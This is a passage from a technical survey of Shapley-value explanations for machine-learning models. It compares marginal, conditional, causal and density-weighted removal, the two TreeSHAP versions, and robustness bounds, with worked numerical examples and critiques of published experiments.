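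Changing the list of features also explains why Sundararajan and Najmi say that conditional Shapley values are not linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the two models' scores. In their example, they explain each model with one feature and the combined model with two. When all three explanations include both features, the scores add up.

Chen and colleagues argue that both kinds of removal are useful and that the purpose of the explanation determines which one to use. They reject the idea that the disagreement between the two is a flaw in Shapley values. Marginal removal is "true to the model," so it suits someone who wants to know how a particular model produces its outputs. Conditional removal is "true to the data," so it suits someone using the model to learn about the world. They think most uses of explainable AI focus on the model.

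### Three tests by Chen and colleagues

To illustrate the model-focused purpose, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features twice, by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. For each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time in ranked order. After each replacement they recorded the log odds of default, a rescaled probability that logistic regression computes as a weighted sum. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

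The result could hardly have been different, because setting feature $i$ to its average lowers a weighted sum by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value. Ranking by marginal values therefore puts the largest reductions first, and no other ranking can lower the output faster. Chen and colleagues more or less say this when they explain the result. The experiment does show that conditional values are a poor guide to which inputs to alter, because they give credit to features that have little or no effect on the output.

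The test is less informative about what would help a real applicant. The features included age, which applicants can't change to the average, and someone who really changed their income would probably change several other entries on the form too. The test changes one entry and leaves the rest as they were, which is the kind of intervention marginal removal describes.

A second dataset shows how conditional removal treats a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues took records of 25,535 people from NHANES, a US health survey, and trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they explained the model using only those four features, the conditional scores were much like the marginal ones. When they added body mass index to the explanation, conditional removal gave it credit and the relative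 importance of the other features fell, while marginal removal gave it none. Presumably most of that credit came from waist circumference, which tends to be larger in heavier people. The experiment doesn't show which method is better, because Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of how much credit body mass index deserved.

The experiment on the data-focused purpose had a known answer, because Chen and colleagues chose which genes determined the outcome. From data on the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, they picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using marginal Shapley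 values and once using conditional ones. The 40 causal genes appeared earlier in both rankings than they would in a random ordering, and at each point in the list the conditional ranking had included more of them than the marginal one.

This test also favours conditional removal, though less heavily. When several genes rise and fall together, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. Marginal removal gives every dropped gene a score of zero, so it cannot recover a causal gene that Lasso discarded. Conditional removal can recover it through its correlation with the gene that Lasso kept. But conditional removal also credits some of the 960 genes that had no effect on the response, and it would have lost if those had outranked the causal ones. The result therefore depended on how the genes' activity was correlated, and could not have been predicted from the definitions alone.

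Chen and colleagues then replaced Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear regression whose penalty encourages correlated features to share the weight. Marginal values found more causal genes with this model than with Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values had done with Lasso. Spreading the credit among correlated genes apparently helped, and it made little difference whether this happened in the explanation or in the model. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. A biologist who can choose the model may therefore not need conditional removal, but an auditor who has to explain somebody else's model can't switch to an Elastic Net.

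All three experiments used linear models, so they don't test the main objection to marginal removal. In a linear model each feature has the same effect everywhere, so impossible inputs do no harm. They might do a lot of harm in a neural network or a collection of decision trees, where an explanation that is true to the model would partly reflect its behaviour on inputs it will never receive. The purpose of an explanation is a good way to choose which average to compute, but both averages still have the problems that Kumar and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work might rewrite models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two averages would agree.

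### Two versions of TreeSHAP

In practice, the software often determines which kind of removal is used. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm that computes Shapley values for decision trees and for models that combine many trees, has two versions.

The interventional version computes marginal Shapley values using a background dataset. The path-dependent version follows both branches wherever a tree splits on a removed feature, and weights each branch by the number of training cases that went down it. The tree stores these counts, so this version needs no background dataset.

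Kumar and colleagues class the path-dependent version as conditional but note that it gives no credit to features outside the model, since the trees contain no information about them. In the running example, it would give feature 2 a score of zero. It can also differ from both marginal and conditional removal when the tree uses all the features. For example, a tree might output 1 if two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is 1 in half of all cases, and the two agree 80% of the time. The tree splits on feature 1 first, and the input is $(1, 1)$.

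| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| feature 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **0.3, 0.3** | **0.3, 0.3** | **0.45, 0.15** |

If only feature 1 is known, the algorithm follows the branch for $x_1 = 1$ before it reaches the split on feature 2. Feature 2 is also 1 in 80% of the training cases on that branch, so the average is 0.8, as in conditional removal. If only feature 2 is known, the algorithm first reaches the split on feature 1 and weights its branches equally, without using the value of feature 2 to predict feature 1, so the average is 0.5, as in marginal removal.

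The two features have identical roles in the function and in the data, yet one gets three times the credit of the other. A tree that split on feature 2 first would produce the same outputs but swap the two scores. Scott Lundberg, who co-developed the method, told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that it assumes "the distribution generated by the tree," which can differ from one tree to another.

The default version depends on the library and often on whether the user supplies data. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that the SHAP package used the interventional version by default whenever the user provided a reference dataset. According to older SHAP documentation, the default without a dataset was the path-dependent version. The current documentation lists the default as "auto," which presumably follows the same rule. In shapiq, a package that also computes interactions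 between features, the path-dependent version is the default and the interventional version is an option.

An analyst who passes a background dataset to SHAP and then explains the same trees with shapiq's default settings may therefore get two different sets of Shapley values without deliberately choosing between them. A study that reports such scores needs to state which version it used and, for the interventional version, the background data.

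## Removal that follows a causal graph

Neither marginal nor conditional removal accounts for why features are correlated. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give the example of a model that predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose we know only the employee's education. Marginal removal draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, so it ignores education's effect on seniority. Conditional removal draws both from employees with the same education, so the ages it draws depend on education, even though education doesn't affect age. We might prefer to let education influence the draw of seniority but not the draw of age.

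Causal removal does this, but it needs a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. To set education with Pearl's do-operator, we erase the arrows that point into it, fix its value, and let the effects spread along the arrows that lead out of it. Janzing and colleagues applied the operator only to a model's inputs, whereas causal removal applies it to the features of the real person:

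$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

### Putting causes before effects

The first attempt to bring causal knowledge into Shapley values kept the same replacement values but changed the orders in which features are added. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object to the symmetry postulate, which gives two features equal scores if they add the same amount to every set. When one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry splits the credit evenly, but someone who knows which one is the cause may want to give it all the credit.

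Without symmetry, the remaining postulates allow any weights $w(\pi)$ on the possible orders $\pi$, provided the weights add up to 1:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr].$$

Frye and colleagues give equal weight to every ordering of the features in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the others. A root cause, a feature that no other feature affects, then gets credit for everything it reveals about the features it influences, while those features get credit only for what they add. The analyst doesn't need a complete graph, because even one known relationship rules out some orderings. Frye and colleagues use conditional removal throughout, so a score measures what a feature reveals, not its causal effect.

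In one test on census data, a neural network predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. The only causal knowledge used was that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, among other things, and because it is added before them, its asymmetric value includes the accuracy gained from what it reveals about them.

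The reverse ordering can help detect discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions. In the first, men did better only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. The two sets had nearly the same admission rates, with 62% of men and 38% of women admitted in the first and 64% and 36% in the second. With department placed before gender, gender correctly scored zero in the first case and above zero in the second.

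This works only if someone has already decided that choice of department is a fair reason for a gap. The experiment also doesn't show that asymmetric values are necessary. In the fair data, admission depends only on test score and department, so a classifier that learned this perfectly would ignore gender, and marginal removal would also give gender a score of zero.

Frye and colleagues' third dataset consisted of one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 steps. Ordering the steps by time gave nearly all the credit to the first 25. They then trained a separate classifier on each opening stretch of the recording, and the accuracy of these classifiers closely followed the running total of the credit. That is good evidence that the credit predicts how well a classifier would do with a shorter recording. But each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, so the first 25 steps got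 the credit because they came first and not because they have any special medical significance.

### Setting a feature instead of observing it

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) instead keep all the orders, weight them equally, and replace conditional removal with causal removal.

In the running example, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the correlation between the features is 0.8 and the input is $(1, 1)$. If feature 1 is fasting glucose, feature 2 could be a hormone that raises glucose, a later measurement that glucose raises, or a blood fat that rises with glucose because a hidden condition affects both. These cases have different causal graphs, but all three graphs are compatible with exactly the same data.

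| Causal graph | $v_{\text{causal}}(\{2\})$ | Asymmetric values | Causal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| hidden common cause | 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |

In the first graph, setting feature 2 to 1 raises the average of feature 1 to 0.8, just as observing it would. Asymmetric values use only the order in which feature 2 is added first, so feature 2 gets 0.8 and feature 1 gets the remaining 0.2. Causal values average this with the other order, in which feature 1 is added first and gets the full 1.

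In the second graph, setting feature 2 does not change feature 1, so feature 2's causal score is zero. Its asymmetric score is also zero, because feature 1 comes first and feature 2 then contributes nothing more. Frye and colleagues suggest another order for emphasising immediate causes, which would put feature 2 first and give $(0.2, 0.8)$. This is strange, because feature 2 affects neither feature 1 nor the output.

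When the features have a hidden common cause, neither comes before the other, so asymmetric values allow both orders and equal the ordinary conditional values. Feature 2 gets 0.4 because it is informative. Its causal value is 0 because changing the blood fat wouldn't change the glucose.

Asymmetric values can also change when an arrow with no effect is added to the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, where each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from feature 1 to feature 2, the asymmetric values become 0 for feature 1 and ½ for feature 2, although the data and the model are unchanged. The causal values stay at ¼ each.

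### Direct and indirect effects

Causal removal also makes it possible to divide a feature's score into two parts. Let $K$ be the set of features that arrive before feature $i$ in some order, and $R$ the set that arrive after it. Then

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_K, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_K)\bigr] - v(K),$$
$$\text{indirect} = v(K \cup \{i\}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_K, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_K)\bigr].$$

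The direct part is the change in output when the model receives the new value of feature $i$ and the remaining features stay as they were. The indirect part is the further change in output when those features shift in response to the new value. Averaging each part over the feature orderings gives two terms that sum to the Shapley value.

In the first graph, feature 1's score of 0.6 is entirely direct and feature 2's score of 0.4 is entirely indirect. Marginal removal ignores how the other features would change in response, so it can only measure direct effects. Heskes and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because a root cause such as a genetic marker could get no credit even if it strongly influences the prediction.

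The drawback is that causal values violate Sundararajan and Najmi's dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. Splitting the score at least shows that the model itself does not use feature 2.

### Working with a partial graph

Few analysts could draw a complete causal graph of their features, so Heskes and colleagues require less information. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order and states, for each group, whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. Obesity and sleep apnoea, for example, might share a genetic cause, or each might make the other worse.

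To compute $v(S)$, the algorithm goes through the groups in order and samples the removed features given their causes, using the actual values of kept causes and the sampled values of removed ones. If the members of a group share a hidden common cause, setting one member doesn't change the distribution of the others. If the members affect each other, setting one changes the distribution of the others as it would under conditional removal.

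When all features are in a single group, causal Shapley values reduce to one of the two older methods. They equal marginal values if the features share a hidden common cause, and conditional values if the features influence one another. So anyone who reads marginal Shapley values as effects in the world is assuming that no feature affects any other, which is seldom plausible.

For their main experiment, Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. They then compared its predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it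 between season and temperature.

Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal version here because it includes both influences, though they accept that asymmetric values may suit events with a clear order in time. The experiment has no correct answer to compare with, and they say user studies should test whether people find these explanations more useful.

Causal removal can produce off-manifold inputs, just as marginal removal does, even if the graph is reasonable. Heskes and colleagues represented the time of year by a sine and a cosine, whose squares add up to 1 on any real date. Their graph treated the pair as having a hidden common cause, so when the algorithm keeps the cosine for 1 July and removes the sine, it draws the sine without regard to the cosine. Most of the resulting inputs correspond to no date.

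### Credit for arrows

When each feature gets one score, a cause and its effect must share the credit for any influence that passes through both. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object that a feature can lose credit under causal values because the graph includes features further downstream. They instead assign credit to the arrows between features.

Shapley Flow compares the input with a background case. Every variable starts at its background value. An arrow in the causal graph then passes its source's new value to its target, which updates, and the change continues along a route until it reaches the model's output. Every arrow on that route gets credit for the resulting change in output. The final scores average this credit over all the orders in which changes can travel through the graph if each route is finished before another starts.

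In the first graph of the running example, with a background of $(0, 0)$, the scores are:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| feature 2 → feature 1 | 0.8 |
| other influences → feature 1 | 0.2 |
| feature 1 → output | 1 |
| feature 2 → output | 0 |

The credit entering feature 1 equals the credit leaving it. The last two rows are the marginal values, $(1, 0)$, and the first two contain the asymmetric values, 0.8 for feature 2 and 0.2 for whatever else determines feature 1. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that marginal and asymmetric values describe the same system cut at different places. Because the arrows into the output describe the model and the others describe the world, an analyst can see which scores would change if a relationship between the features no longer held.

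Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, for which they could calculate each feature's direct and indirect effects exactly. On randomly generated graphs with ten variables, marginal removal got the direct effects right but missed the indirect ones by an average of 1.1. Asymmetric values were off by 1.2 on direct effects and 1.1 on indirect ones. Shapley Flow made no errors. This confirms that the algorithm works, but the comparison favors Shapley Flow, because the correct answers came from the same graph it used and the other methods give each feature only one number for both effects.

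Another example is a tree-based model of death risk, trained on the health records of 9,932 people. For one 40-year-old, compared with a 35-year-old, age got a score of 0.10 with marginal removal, 0.16 with asymmetric values and −0.26 with conditional removal. The negative score seems to mean that being older protected this person. Wang and colleagues traced it to the person's magnesium level, which was typical of someone older than 40. In orders where magnesium came before age, adding the true age therefore lowered the expected risk. The asymmetric score avoids this because age comes before magnesium in the graph, and it is higher than the marginal score because it includes the effect of age through blood pressure.

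### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

A model can use a feature that has no effect on the real outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose feature 2 causes feature 1 and the outcome depends only on feature 2, but the model relies on feature 1 as a stand-in. The causal Shapley values for the model's output are still $(0.6, 0.4)$. Someone who wants to change the real outcome needs different scores, because changing feature 1 would not affect it.

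Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define *do-Shapley values* for this purpose. They replace the model's output with the real outcome $Y$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

If the outcome in the example equals feature 2 plus noise, the do-Shapley values are $(0, 1)$. Jung and colleagues use the example of a video streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts, software bugs and other factors contribute to keeping customers. The company can't run customer retention on altered inputs as it could a model, so it has to infer the effects from its records.

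The distinction matters most when features are effects of the outcome, as symptoms are of a disease. *cc-Shapley* (2026) examines a case with two features, one of them a suppressor, which helps a model mainly by cancelling unwanted variation in another feature. Causal Shapley values gave the suppressor a negative score, which *cc-Shapley* calls false. The score would mislead someone studying the disease, but it may describe the model correctly, since a model typically uses a suppressor by subtracting it. Do-Shapley values discard any association that isn't causal, so they give no credit to a symptom, even if it is useful for diagnosis.

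Even do-Shapley values don't fully explain one person's outcome. Parafita and colleagues point out that the values add up to the difference between two averages, but an employee may earn more or less than the average for people with the same characteristics. If the noise is additive and shares no hidden cause with the features, the difference between the employee's pay and that average can have its own score.

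### Estimating the effects from data

Without experiments, an analyst has to derive each $v(S)$ from observed data and the graph. In the salary example, the expected salary after setting education to $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(e)] = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid e, A]\bigr],$$

where $A$ is age. The analyst estimates the average salary for that level of education at each age, then averages over the ages of the whole workforce. Hidden common causes can make such a formula impossible. Jung and colleagues prove that the data and the graph are sufficient if no variable is linked to one of its direct effects by a hidden common cause or a chain of them. They also offer three estimators, one of which is designed to tolerate some errors in the fitted models, and report that simulations agreed with their theory.

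Each set $S$ can need its own formula and its own fitted models. Parafita and colleagues avoid this by training one model of the entire causal system, which learns how each variable depends on its causes. They can then set any group of variables and simulate the consequences. In an experiment on synthetic data with a known graph, repeated 30 times, flexible models gave estimates close to the true do-Shapley values, while a linear model did poorly.

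They also save time by recognising sets that must have the same value. If A affects the outcome only through B, then once B is set, setting A as well makes no difference. In sparse graphs this removed up to about 90% of the calculations. The saving disappears when every feature feeds directly into the output, which is normal for a model that uses all its inputs.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) computes the scores exactly from a learned causal model. The amount of computation grows with the number of sets that remain after this kind of merging, which can be as small as the number of features or as large as $2^d$. The scores are exact only relative to the learned model, which also supplies the true values they are compared with, so if the model misrepresents the world, the scores do too.

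### Who draws the graph?

The analyst usually supplies the causal graph. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, requires the user to supply the causal order and, for causal values, to state which groups have a hidden common cause. Wang and colleagues based the graph for their health data on what they call their limited understanding, and they describe it as an oversimplification. Algorithms can propose graphs from data, but Frye and colleagues warn that the algorithms' performance varies greatly. Bucur (2025), who helped develop causal Shapley values, nevertheless recommends using whatever causal information is available, including partial graphs and estimated strengths.

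That advice is reasonable if the partial information is right. In the running example, an analyst who reverses the arrow between the features changes feature 2's asymmetric score from 0 to 0.8. The analyst can't detect the error from the total, because the scores still add up to 1. More data wouldn't help either, because the three graphs imply the same normal distribution. Parafita and colleagues found that models with a better fit gave more accurate do-Shapley values, but all of those models had the correct graph. They acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph.

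The choice of graph can also serve somebody's interests. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not race. An auditor might draw an arrow from race to postcode, arguing that discrimination has restricted where people can live. The lender might say that family wealth explains both. With the running example's numbers, race gets a causal score of 0.4 under the auditor's graph and zero under the lender's. Deciding which graph is right requires evidence about housing rather than about the model.

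## What a model's output means on inputs unlike its data

Fixed baselines, marginal removal and causal removal can all create off-manifold inputs, and the explanation then uses the model's outputs for those inputs. Whether it should use them depends partly on what is unusual about the inputs.

### Impossible, rare and unfamiliar inputs

Some off-manifold inputs are impossible, so even a very large dataset would never include them. One is the record in Kumar and colleagues' example whose product column doesn't match the two columns it multiplies. Others are possible but rare, such as the very tall man who weighs 45 kilograms, and a large enough dataset would include them.

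An input can also be unfamiliar to a particular model, meaning it produces internal values unlike those the training data produced. For example, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels "dog." If an analyst blacks out pixels to explain the classifier's output on a photograph of a dog, the scores will partly reflect that tendency.

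A rare input isn't always unfamiliar, as with $(2, -2)$ in the running example, where the model ignores the second feature.

### Two models that agree on all the data

Training adjusts a model to bring its outputs on the training examples closer to the right answers. If two models give the same outputs on all those examples, the data provide no reason to prefer either. Their behaviour on other inputs depends on factors besides the data, such as the type of model and any penalty on the weights.

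To see what this does to explanations, suppose the correlation in the running example is 1 instead of 0.8, so the two features are always equal. Compare the models

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, \qquad h(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2).$$

On every possible data point $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, so $h = f$, and the two models give the same outputs on any test set. But marginal removal keeps the known feature at 1 and replaces the other with draws from the whole population, which average 0. The average output of $h$ is then $11 \times 1 - 10 \times 0 = 11$ if only feature 1 is known, and $11 \times 0 - 10 \times 1 = -10$ if only feature 2 is known.

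| Known features | $f$, marginal | $h$, marginal | $f$ or $h$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(11, −10)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

For $h$ with marginal removal, feature 1 adds 11 and feature 2 adds −10, whichever comes first. With conditional removal, knowing one feature reveals the other, so the models run only on real data points, where their outputs are identical.

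The 10 is arbitrary. Replacing it with any other number $c$ gives marginal scores of $(1 + c, -c)$, so a suitable $c$ produces any pair of scores that add up to 1 without changing any prediction on real data. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights, would give $c = -0.5$ (apart from slight shrinkage) because that splits the weight equally. The marginal scores would then be $(0.5, 0.5)$ and would reflect the penalty as much as the data.

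*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) reports a similar test with four features, the first two identical. One logistic regression put a weight of 5 on the first feature and none on the second, and the other did the reverse. The two models' Shapley values were almost the same with conditional removal but could differ greatly with marginal removal or a fixed baseline. When Lin and colleagues lowered the correlation between the first two features, the advantage of conditional removal shrank, because the models' outputs began to differ on real data too.

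The linear example works only if the correlation is almost perfect. At a correlation of 0.99, the gap between $f$ and $h$ would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, larger than that of $f$, so an ordinary test would expose the difference. More flexible models can match on all realistic inputs and differ only on unrealistic ones, and someone can deliberately build a model to behave differently on those inputs.

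### Should the explanations differ?

On one view, which is in line with Kumar and colleagues' objection to marginal removal, the scores of 11 and −10 describe arbitrary extrapolation. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, hold that a model should be characterised mainly by its behaviour on the data. Lin and colleagues distinguish *weak implementation invariance*, which requires the same attributions for two models that agree on every conceivable input, from *strong implementation invariance*, which requires the same attributions for two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Conditional removal meets the strong standard, while baselines and marginal removal meet only the weak one.

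But $h$ does differ from $f$. Suppose the features are readings from two thermometers in the same tank. If the second thermometer starts to read 0.5 too low, the output of $f$ doesn't change, while the output of $h$ rises by 5. An engineer choosing between the models would want to know this. The marginal scores reveal the difference, but the conditional scores don't, and neither would any test on data recorded while both thermometers worked.

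Whether a model's output on inputs unlike its data matters depends on whether the relationships between its features could change in use. If software always calculates one column as the product of two others, the model's response to a wrong product will never matter. But thermometers can fail, and a hospital can change one of its laboratory tests but not another, so the model's response to unusual combinations of these measurements can matter.

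Even then, marginal removal is a crude check. It pairs one thermometer's reading with a random reading from the population, as if the two instruments were in different tanks, whereas a real fault might shift the reading only slightly. This doesn't matter for $h$, which responds at the same rate to mismatches of any size. But a neural network's response to a large mismatch may be a poor guide to its response to a small one.

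### How far the scores can move

Lin and colleagues prove limits on how much an explanation can change when the model changes. For Shapley values with $d$ features,

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\max|f - f'|.$$

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores. The maximum on the right covers only inputs that can occur in the data for conditional removal, but all conceivable inputs for baseline or marginal removal. For $f$ and $h$, the first maximum is zero and the second is infinite, so the theorem guarantees that their conditional scores are identical but doesn't limit how much their marginal scores can differ.

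Engineers routinely compress models, and Lin and colleagues suggest that explanations of an accurate compressed copy should be similar to those of the original. With marginal removal, the copy would have to match the original on every input, which good results on test data can't establish.

A more general result covers cases in between. Suppose two models differ by at most $\delta$ in some region, and no output of either is larger than $B$ in size. If a share $Q$ of the inputs used to calculate $v(S)$ falls in the region, then

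$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le \delta Q + 2B(1 - Q).$$

For predicted probabilities, $B$ is 1. If the models differ by at most 0.01 in the region and 99% of the inputs fall there, the two values of $v(S)$ differ by at most about 0.03. If only half the inputs fall there, the bound is 1.005, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee when the input changes and the model stays the same. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change, then $v(S)$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ under baseline or marginal removal. Under conditional removal the limit is $L + 2BM$, where $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the removed features shifts as the kept ones change. For example, a small change in a patient's age also changes which patients supply the replacement values.

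In Lin and colleagues' simulations, conditional scores did change the most under small changes to the input. But the limits on how much scores can change are worst cases. For two perfectly correlated features, the conditional limit was infinite, and the changes they measured were far smaller.

### Discarding draws that are far from the data

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise. They choose a region $\mathcal{Z}$ that represents the data, draw replacement values as in marginal removal, and discard any draw that puts the assembled input outside the region:

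$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

(Their general definition also allows draws that follow a causal graph.) The region might be the set of points whose density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data.

In the running example, with the correlation back at 0.8, let $\mathcal{Z}$ contain all inputs whose two features differ by no more than a chosen width. When the width is 1 and only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the method keeps draws of $x_1$ between 0 and 2, which average 0.72.

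| Maximum difference | Share of data in region | $v(\{2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 100% | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.28 | (0.86, 0.14) |
| 1 | 89% | 0.72 | (0.64, 0.36) |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.92 | (0.54, 0.46) |

Feature 2 gets credit although the model ignores it, and it gets more when the region is narrower. With a width of 0.5, it scores higher than the 0.4 it gets from conditional removal. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored feature scores zero if the region sets a separate range for each feature and the ignored feature always falls within its range. But separate ranges can exclude only extreme values, and the main reason to restrict the draws is to exclude strange combinations of ordinary values.

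In return, the method guarantees that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$, their values of $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ outside $\mathcal{Z}$. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, of all the ways to draw replacement values that give this kind of guarantee, none stays closer to the original draws.

Taufiq and colleagues say that conditional removal lacks the guarantee. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions. Lin and colleagues' theorem compares the models on all possible data, while Taufiq and colleagues let them differ by any amount on a small part of it. If two models differ by $K$ on 0.1% of real cases, their average outputs differ by $K/1000$, which can be arbitrarily large unless $K$ is bounded.

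Taufiq and colleagues simulated data with 100, 200 or 500 features, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. The model returned $x_1$ inside a region that held 99.9% of the data and added $10x_2$ outside it. They explained 500 inputs and counted how often feature 1 had the largest score. It did for fewer than 10% of the inputs with marginal removal, fewer than half with conditional removal, and more than 80% with the restricted method.

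They also explained a classifier for the records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier's output depended only on race for realistic records and on two invented columns for other inputs. The restricted method ranked race first for most defendants and attributed nothing to the invented columns. Marginal and conditional removal both ranked an invented column first more often than they ranked race first.

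These tests favour the restricted method in two ways. Taufiq and colleagues treat the marginal scores of the unaltered model as correct, so conditional removal scores worse because it shares credit between correlated features, as it is designed to do. In the test on defendants, they altered the model outside a certain region and then restricted the draws to that same region. An analyst with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know where its behaviour changes.

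Taufiq and colleagues also report failures of their own method. At a correlation of 0.99, its scores closely resembled conditional scores because the region had become very thin. In another simulation, when the region held only 80% of the data, the scores for an irrelevant feature were no longer centred on zero.

### Multiplying the output by the density

Yeh and colleagues keep unrealistic inputs but reduce their influence. With a baseline $b$, they define

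$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $p$ is the density of the data. An impossible input has a density of zero, so the model's output there doesn't matter.

They derive this formula from seven axioms about $v$:

- *Linearity*: combining models, or combining densities, combines the values in the same proportions.
- *Symmetry*: two features with the same role in both $f$ and $p$ are interchangeable.
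- *Dummy player*: a feature that affects neither $f$ nor $p$ adds nothing.
- *Null player*: with no features known, $v$ depends only on $f$ and $p$ at the baseline.
- *Efficiency*: the total to divide is $f(x)p(x) - f(b)p(b)$.
- *Set relevance*: $v(S)$ depends only on inputs that share the kept values $x_S$.
- *Robustness*: if $|f_1 - f_2|\,p$ is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, then $v(S)$ changes by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$.

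Yeh and colleagues prove that only their formula satisfies all seven axioms, and note that the proof doesn't require efficiency. Conditional removal fails the robustness axiom because it divides by the density of the kept values. When those values are rare, it averages only over low-density inputs, where the two models being compared can differ a lot under the axiom.

The theorem is only as persuasive as its axioms, which treat the density as part of what needs explaining. If a model outputs 1 for every input, each feature in the running example still gets a score of about −0.06 with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, because $(1, 1)$ is less common than $(0, 0)$. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, since both features affect the density.

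Taufiq and colleagues give a more awkward example. Let $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, where the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and standard normal. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so multiplying it by $f$ cancels $x_1$. As a result, $x_2$ gets all the credit and $x_1$ gets a score of zero, even though $x_1$ is the only feature the model uses.

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year and gave some weight to sex. They then altered the network's behavior on unrealistic inputs while preserving its prediction for over 99% of test cases. The score for sex fell sharply with a fixed baseline and with marginal removal, by more than half with two estimates of conditional removal, and only slightly with density weighting.

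The result for conditional removal is less damaging than it looks. For one of the two estimates, which came from a surrogate, Yeh and colleagues altered the surrogate instead of the network. The other estimate weighted sampled inputs by an estimated density that they kept above zero, so unrealistic inputs may still have had some influence. An exact conditional average should usually have changed very little, because the altered network made nearly the same predictions on real cases.

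In deletion tests on photographs, where lower scores are better, density weighting scored 0.207 and a fixed baseline 0.270 when the tests measured $f$ times $p$. When they measured $f$ alone, the baseline did better, with 0.504 against 0.549. Each method was better at identifying what affects the quantity it explains, which is a reason to be wary of density weighting for explaining the model's output, however stable it is.

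### How far is an input from the data?

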